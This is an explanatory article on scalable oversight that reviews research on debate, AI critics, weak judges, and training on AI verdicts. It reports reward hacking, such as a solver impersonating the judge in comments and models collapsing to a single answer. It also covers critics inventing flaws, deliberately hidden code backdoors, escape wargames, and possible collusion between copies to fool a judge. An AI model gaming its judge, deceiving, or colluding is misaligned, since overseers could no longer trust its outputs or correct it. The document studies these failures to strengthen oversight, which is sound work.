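Extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability and every point of ability adds one point of skill on both sides. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps of 200 points each succeed 6% of the time. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%.

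Engels and colleagues used the skill they measured in each game to estimate the highest success rate for a 400-point gap in general ability, with as many steps as improved that rate.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players which of them is secretly eliminating the rest | 13.5% |
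| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model has deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping from a company | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who guesses at random succeeds 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Success generally falls further as the gap grows, approaching 50% in Debate.

The effect of model capability is more encouraging for debate. More capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates, at least on a set of questions about common misconceptions. In Backdoor Code, capability helped attackers more than overseers, but mostly because more capable attackers wrote backdoors that worked more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

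Engels and colleagues tested single steps and extrapolated these percentages for whole chains, assuming that each step succeeds or fails independently. The opponents were instructed to deceive but not trained to, and in Debate they always argued against each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. A developer planning such a chain today would have to measure both sides' skill again, preferably on the task it wants to oversee.

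## When a critic helps a weaker judge

The theorems about debate assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. Researchers who test real models with fallible judges usually ask the simpler question of whether debate leads to better verdicts than consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. The transit evaluator is also in that position if all it has is the stronger system's case for plan A.

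Early results depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read, though the debaters could show it verified quotes. Human judges picked the correct answer from two options 60% of the time unaided, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Model judges did so 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested nine tasks, including six where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but on those six it was generally little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gain probably came from debaters passing on pieces of the story.

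Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. If the consultant could choose its answer and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%.

Kenton and colleagues also tested this fairer version, which they call open consultancy. The judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Adding an opponent made the judges slightly less likely to accept right choices and much less likely to accept wrong ones.

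### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), each side argues for its own conclusion. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

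There were 976 competitive-programming problems, whose solutions were marked by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution.

Most of the solutions were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have had a respectable accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Precision for right solutions is the share of accepted solutions that are right, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. F1 combines them:

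F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If 80 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for right solutions but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Wrong solutions accepted: consultancy | Wrong solutions accepted: debate |
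|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 38% | 43% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published error counts and are approximate because the runs covered slightly different sets of problems. The gains in the first three rows are statistically clear. The results in the last two rows are compatible with either no effect or a gain of a few points.

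In the three successful pairings, debate led the judge to accept fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. After consultancy, the larger Qwen judge was about 1.6 times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one. After debate, this likelihood ratio was about 2.9. For the Gemini judge, it rose from about 2.0 to 4.5. These improvements are useful, but if right and wrong solutions are equally common, a ratio of 2.9 still leaves a 26% chance that an accepted solution is wrong.

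A critic can also help a judge that rejects too many correct solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions when it saw only the solution. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance rate by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and by about nine for incorrect ones.

### Why the critic helped only some judges

According to Elasky and colleagues, the pairings differ because a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims.

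To test whether the critic had an advantage, they compared its macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was less than a point ahead or slightly behind. A model being better at checking solutions than at producing them wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed, since that was true in all five.

A better judge has less to gain from a critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the arguments, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score after debate stayed near 0.83. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions also cut the advantage, to 7.3 points. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test, which seems to have led it to overrule correct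 solutions when it had no critic.

To find out whether judges were checking claims, the researchers had Claude Opus mark whether each transcript showed the judge doing its own work, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. In the successful pairings, judges did their own work in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It apparently relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking. No person validated Claude's labels, but the drop is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

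One programming problem shows how a judge can check a critic's claim. The task was to build a tree, a network of points branching out from a root, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. With n points, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without a debate, the larger Qwen judge reran the sample inputs, which all worked, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge derived it independently, tried a new input with three points, and found that the program built a tree with a larger total than the input specified.

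The gpt-oss judge missed a different error that it had an equally good chance to catch. The critic correctly warned that the program would fail on an input of 0. The judge then wrote a table of test cases in which the program handled 0 with a special rule, although the program had no such rule, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

This experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. The successful pairings also used more capable models, which could explain some of the difference.

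### People who couldn't check the facts

The transit evaluator can trace some of the critic's claims but not all of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people who could check almost nothing. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was assigned a true statement to defend, and another copy a false one. For example, one argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other argued that the country had only funded research and concluded that the flights weren't viable.

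Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words. The participants were not experts, and the rules forbade them to look anything up. They chose a statement and rated their confidence before reading the debate, then did both again afterwards. The five experiments produced 507 human judgments, but the main comparison rests on 172 of them:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
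| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

The debate group happened to start below 50% accuracy, so even random changes of mind would have raised its score. But random changes would affect right and wrong answers at the same rate. In the debate group, 35% of those who started out wrong changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who started out right. After consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. Debate seems to have moved people towards the truth, while consultancy changed right and wrong answers at similar rates and made people more confident.

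Yet 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference between the two groups' final scores is small enough that it could also be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects mistakes than that people can reliably judge such claims after reading a debate.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), supports the same conclusion. People judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

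### Combining several judges

Carro and colleagues got their highest human accuracy by combining judgments. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, then weighted each person's vote by stated confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%, so the weighting added only two correct groups. The researchers formed the groups after collecting the data, and a new experiment would be a stronger test.

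Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgments were that confident. In another experiment, groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, but this did not help. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
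|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so debate could not help them much. The researchers also instructed models to start from a true or false belief about the general topic. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Claude Sonnet 4. These results are harder to interpret, because a model that keeps its false belief may just be following instructions.

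Panels of identical models shared errors, as repeated samples from one model do. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the difference in models may not explain all of the benefit.

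### What the two experiments support

The two experiments differ in ways that matter to an evaluator. Elasky and colleagues let the critic argue for whichever side it believed, and their judges could test a disputed line of code. Carro and colleagues made one debater lie in every debate, and their human judges had only the arguments and their own general knowledge.

The code and puzzle results support using a critic when it knows more than the judge and the judge can test its objections. If the critic warns that a bridge on plan A's route is too low, the judge can send someone to measure it. The experiment doesn't show whether a critic would help with a claim that nobody can test, such as that residents will block a demolition. It also didn't involve human judges.

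The experiment with people supports showing a layperson both sides of a factual dispute. The critic's advantage was probably large, but many judges improved even though they could do little checking. They may have relied on which story was more coherent. The design may have made that easier than usual, because the lying debater also had to defend a broader falsehood. It had to argue that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic airliner in order to deny that the flight ban had restricted a market, and its opponent could respond by mentioning Concorde. A false assumption hidden in a ridership forecast would be much harder to expose.

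Neither experiment trained the debaters to win, so neither shows how a critic would behave after learning what persuades the judge.

### Real flaws and invented ones

Critics can help even without a formal debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critiques. The gain was similar for flaws that the summaries' writers had planted to mislead them. But the researchers found no clear sign that models could explain every flaw they could detect. A critic may therefore recognise a bad plan without being able to say what is wrong with it, so an evaluator should ask for an overall verdict as well as a list of flaws.

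*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that critiques could be graded against known flaws. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

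The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed the critique to human reviewers, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Other reviewers, who rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, found problems that serious only 6% of the time. The 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, and reading the critique may have swayed some reviewers. About three quarters of the reported problems were minor, mistaken or unconvincing.

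The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include both a real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real ones. The contractors often deleted the model's comments, which presumably explains much of the improvement.

More recent praise for AI reviewers doesn't show how often they invent flaws. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey at a large AI conference, with 5,834 responses, in which respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the survey measured how accurate the reviews seemed, and a convincing invented flaw could make a review seem more accurate.

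The critics in the code and puzzle experiment are more informative, because Elasky and colleagues knew which solutions were right. Their counts imply the following:

| Critic | Wrong solutions it approved | Objections that were mistaken | Likelihood ratio of approval, for "right" | Likelihood ratio of an objection, for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 27% | 15% | 3.5 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 3% | 4.5 | 61 |
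| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 8% | 1.9 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 17% | 1.8 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 33% | 2.2 | 3.8 |

Gemini's figure of 61 depends on a single mistaken objection, so the true value could be much lower. Still, every critic's objections were stronger evidence than its approvals. Each critic was a copy of the model that wrote the solution, and two of them approved about half of their model's mistakes.

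The critic made mistaken objections less often on the puzzles than on code. A false claim about a grid is easy to check against the examples, but a false account of what a program does can look convincing to anyone who doesn't run it. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that reduced a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the mistake.

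### Choices for the evaluator

One critique is usually enough for a single verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. Stopping after the opening statement cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6 with the larger Qwen models, and 76 cents instead of $1.55 with Claude Opus. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic brought no clear improvement with the larger Qwen judge and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smallest one.

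More rounds may help if they narrow the disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their differences step by step. For one pair of models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. An evaluator who struggles to follow a debate about plan A could ask both copies to agree on as much as they can and list what they still dispute.

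Whether to assign sides depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A critic that is free to agree provides evidence through its verdict, as the table of likelihood ratios shows. A critic told to attack plan A will object whether the plan is good or bad, so the fact that it objects has a likelihood ratio of 1 and only the content of the objection matters. The evaluator could first ask one copy of the system for its honest verdict on A, then tell another copy to make the strongest case against it. If both requests go to the same copy, the verdict should come first, because a model that has just argued against a plan may stick to that position.

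The evaluator should ask the critic for something it can test. It can do little with "The ridership forecast seems optimistic", but it can check a claim that the forecast counts a bus route's passengers twice. Elasky and colleagues suggest having the judge compare the two sides' accounts of the problem and name the check that would best distinguish them. On the puzzles, their judge most often failed by accepting the proposer's rule and then carefully confirming that the solution followed it.

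A judge's own checks can go wrong too. In one debate, both the proposer and the critic correctly defended a program, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that an earlier line prevented. When a computer can run the test, the actual result is better evidence than a model's prediction. Instructions also need to be tested on the judge that will use them. The simpler prompt that helped the Qwen judge lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of the gpt-oss judge's verdicts were in an unreadable format.

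False acceptances should be measured as a share of wrong solutions, and false rejections as a share of correct ones. After debate, 8.7% of the larger Qwen judge's verdicts were false acceptances, but only about a quarter of the solutions were wrong, and the judge accepted a third of those. The one-third rate is the one to use for a new set of plans, because the 8.7% depends on how many solutions were wrong. If the judge accepts 95% of good plans and 33% of bad ones, about 4% of the accepted plans will be bad when one plan in ten is bad, and 26% will be bad when half of them are.

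Some apparent false acceptances come from mistakes in the answer key. Elasky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a popular set of programming problems, in which judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong solutions after debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. An automated review later flagged defects in 646 of the 1,140 problems. One problem required a value for each day in a range, including the first and last days, so January 1 to 10 should give ten values. Its test required nine, so a judge that correctly accepted a list of ten was counted as wrong.

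## When the verdict becomes a training reward

Nobody had trained the critics in those experiments to win. Evidence that was sound at first can lose its value once a developer trains a system on an evaluator's verdicts.

Suppose an evaluator that is right 75% of the time favours plan A, and a system that is right 90% of the time independently picks A. The odds that A is better are then 3 × 9, or 27 to 1. But if training has taught the system to pick whatever the evaluator favours, its choice adds no evidence. The odds stay at 3 to 1, and an evaluator that still multiplies by 9 is counting its own opinion twice.

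### How a rare flaw takes over

Suppose half of the system's plans are good, and the evaluator accepts 95% of those. Nearly all the others have visible flaws, and the evaluator accepts 33% of them. One plan in a thousand understates maintenance costs in a way the evaluator never notices, and the evaluator accepts all of these. In each round, the developer trains the system to imitate its accepted plans, so each kind of plan becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the evaluator accepts it.

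| Rounds of training | Plans accepted | Plans that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 50% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 96.3% | 74.7% |
| 150 | 99.1% | 18.6% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 1.7% |

Training helps at first because it removes the flaws that the evaluator can see. By round 10, almost every bad plan left has the hidden flaw. The evaluator accepts 95% of good plans and nearly 100% of bad ones, so its approval is now very slight evidence that a plan is bad. Further training then spreads the hidden flaw, because the evaluator accepts plans that have it slightly more often than it accepts good plans. The acceptance rate never falls, so the problem doesn't show up in the evaluator's own records.

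Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. Training on human approval makes research look correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may also be unlike human errors. In their example, an AI doing research names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a human reviewer might not think to check for that.

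### Training with a debate opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can slow this decay. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts supply the reward for training another. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

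In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The share of favourable votes, r, was the solver's reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the vote and received 1 − r. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

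| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. To see whether the judge was still telling right from wrong, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth:

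(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right ones that it rejects. Perfect verdicts score 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth score about 0. If a judge sees 100 right and 100 wrong solutions and accepts 95 of the right ones and 33 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.65. If the system then learns to get 90 of the wrong ones accepted, the coefficient drops to 0.09, although the overall acceptance rate rises from 64% to 92.5%.

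In the baseline, the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily during training. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation did not appear, though the solver still took unjustified shortcuts.

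The two-point gain in peak accuracy is small, and it comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs. It is more useful that accuracy lasted, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't know when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training could explain part of the delay in hacking.

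In a preliminary test, the researchers showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it picked. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness. An evaluator comparing plans A and B therefore can't safely assume that comparisons are harder to game than ratings.

### When the critic exploits the judge

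The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced. A short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error, but at 150 words the critic was already becoming more aggressive.

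The reward also overrode the critic's instructions. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and had learned the same habits as a critic told to attack. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

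Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were least reliable with no critic, more reliable with a critic, and most reliable when the solver could also reply to the critic. The reply, which had not helped the normal judge, raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with one critique. The critic invented quotations and the solver answered in capital letters, yet the exchange still seemed to turn the judge's attention to the mathematics.

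Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less reassuring result. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to propose and criticise solutions to maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. The proposals became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, baseless attacks, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would agree with a solution and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

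Several differences could explain why the judge held up better in one experiment than in the other. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, used more capable models and harder problems, and gave the solver the last word in their three-turn version. They think Wells and colleagues' model had largely mastered its problems before training, which led that team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most.

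The results do agree that a solver can improve while its critic misleads the judge. This can happen if attacks on right solutions succeed less often than attacks on wrong ones, because the solver still gains by being right. That may be enough for a developer who will deploy only the solver. But the transit evaluator wants to rely on the verdict itself, so they can't accept a judge that rejects most good plans.

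### Rewarding agreement

A developer can also train the system without a judge. The system answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This method is called test-time reinforcement learning when the training questions are the ones the system has to answer.

Using the verdict as a training reward often works well at first. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks and found that majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Their version, which also considers similar reasoning and the model's confidence, raised it by 21.7 points.

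Longer training can undo the gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that majority-vote training on one large set of maths problems at first worked about as well as training on true answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question. This maximises the reward, because identical answers always match the majority.

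*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model's responses to two science questions. In one, the model worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every sample answered 0, so both responses earned the full reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tried many settings and several rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement. Nearly all the settings eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. For majority voting, they derive the share of samples that would give the majority answer if training fully optimised one round's reward:

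p′ = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

Here p is the current share of the majority answer, and k is a number above 1 that depends on how far training may move the model. Each round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by k, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a system gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If k is 2, five rounds raise the wrong answer to 96% and cut the right one to less than 3%. A second experiment, which rewarded confidence instead of agreement, showed the same tendency. The researchers trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, and in 22 cases training only strengthened the model's initial preference.

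The most recent results, from November 2026, show both outcomes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five small models on six benchmarks and measured accuracy at the end of training rather than at its highest point during training. Majority-vote training improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. The table gives accuracy before and after training on four of the benchmarks.

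| Model | AMC (maths) | AIME 2025 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MMLU-Pro (maths part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0% → 33.6% | 0.8% → collapse | 24.1% → 23.5% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.3% → 44.8% | 2.4% → 3.3% | 29.6% → 28.8% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% → 52.7% | 6.1% → 17.4% | 34.3% → 36.9% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 46.8% → 53.7% | 8.0% → 15.2% | 25.8% → 28.4% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
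| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5% → 29.9% | 0.3% → collapse | 26.4% → 27.9% | 43.5% → collapse |

Wang and colleagues also developed a method that trains more cautiously on questions where the samples disagree. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 cases, but two of the runs on AIME 2025 still collapsed. Such a method can't detect a confident majority that is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of these majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so they are more common where help is most needed.

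### Scattered errors and shared errors

If voting only strengthens a model's existing preferences, the size of the improvement is surprising. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain it in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches of questions. All the questions in a batch change the same weights, and each question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong majority on one question therefore does little harm if the errors on other questions push the weights in different directions.

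If random errors reverse a share ε of the rewards, the average update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. With 30% of rewards reversed, it is 40% as strong but still points in the right direction. In an experiment that reversed the same share using the same rule for every question, favouring short wrong answers over long right ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. In five models, the errors of majority votes looked much more like random errors than like these systematic ones, but training on true answers still gave better final results than training on majority votes.

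An evaluator who likes tidy maps makes the same mistake on every plan, so a larger batch doesn't cancel it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their solver's tricks carried over so easily to new problems for a similar reason. A phrase that fools the judge may work on any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

Shared directions may also explain why majority-vote training can fail on large sets of questions. He and colleagues found it stable with up to 128 training problems but saw reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models this as a race. Each question slowly settles on its own favourite answer, while a small bias towards one answer for everything collects reward from all the questions at once. More questions slow the first process but not the second. Collapse begins at about this many questions:

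N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

δ is the size of the initial bias, λ measures how strongly the questions share it, and G is larger when the model is less sure of its answers. In the simplest version, with two possible answers and three samples per question, G is 0.51 if the model gives its favourite answer 62% of the time. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, collapse begins at about 900 questions. If the model starts above 79%, it never collapses. The theory did less well on a small neural network, where it ranked runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse.

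### Copies that favour one another

Collapse under majority voting resembles collusion, although the samples never communicate. Similarly, if two copies reviewed each other's plans and training rewarded both whenever they agreed, they could both approve everything.

Debate removes this incentive, because anything that helps the solver hurts the critic. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. Systems that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose beginning with models that don't collude and training them in a way that gives them no reason to start.

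Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this threat. They told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to steer the weakened judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending the solver's mistakes. Training overcame the solver's instruction, and the solver's peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate. But the critic kept inventing flaws, and the judge's verdicts were worse. The test is weak evidence about models that have learned to collude for their own reasons, because prompted behavior is much easier to train away.

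Copies can also mislead an evaluator when they have no incentive to cooperate with each other. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one AI system, each giving evidence that its successor is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, the overall assessment is wrong even if no single paper contains an error beyond its stated uncertainty.

### Different critics, frozen judges and fresh audits

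Using a different model as the critic may not help if that model learned from similar evaluators. Bowkis and colleagues point out that systems trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. *TRUER* (2026) notes that training a checker on the system's own majority answers has the same weakness, because when the majority is wrong, the checker is trained on the wrong answer.

It is also unclear whether the critic has to keep learning. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that using a frozen critic was no better than using none. They cite contrasting work by Gould and colleagues, who approximated training by picking the best of many samples and found that critiques improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic as well added little.

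Freezing the judge keeps it from drifting towards the system it judges, but gives the solver a fixed target to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a weakness in the Go program KataGo by training an attacker against frozen copies of it. Training a solver against a frozen judge is very similar. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless the developer adds something to prevent it.

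He et al. recommend rewards from running programs, proof checkers and simulators, which don't depend on a model's opinion and don't get worse as the system improves. However, rewarding a system only for what these tools can check doesn't train it to get the rest right.

The remaining option is an audit, in which someone checks a sample of outputs by a slower and better method and keeps the results out of the reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. In the example of the hidden maintenance costs, an audit of 40 accepted plans would find about one bad plan after 50 rounds and ten after 100, while the acceptance rate barely moved. The auditor would have to estimate the maintenance costs independently, because a reader who overlooked them as the evaluator did would accept all 40 plans. Each audit also needs a fresh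 sample, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the same 40 cases pass is using the audit as another reward.

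## Testing the evaluator before relying on it

An audit with independently established answers can test the evaluator as well as the system. Before relying on its verdict on plan A, the evaluator can use the same aids to judge outputs whose quality someone else already knows, then count its mistakes.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for such tests called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who lack some of the model's knowledge, try to get good work out of it. Experts, who can judge the work reliably, take no part until the end, when they score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound health advice from a language model without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

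The experts can't help during the test because it simulates a future in which no expert can check the answer. Training the model on doctors' advice might improve its answers, but it wouldn't show that non-experts can supervise it. Bowman and colleagues add that the non-experts should decide for themselves when the model is good enough. The experts then reveal whether the non-experts were right, and the researchers revise the method and try again, with the goal of finding one that works on the first attempt.

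The experiment with a chat assistant was simplified. Answer keys replaced the experts, and participants couldn't retrain the model. They also learned the right answer after each question, which a real evaluator would not. One task used exam questions, and the other used questions about a long story that participants had five minutes to read, instead of the usual 15 to 30.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
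|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
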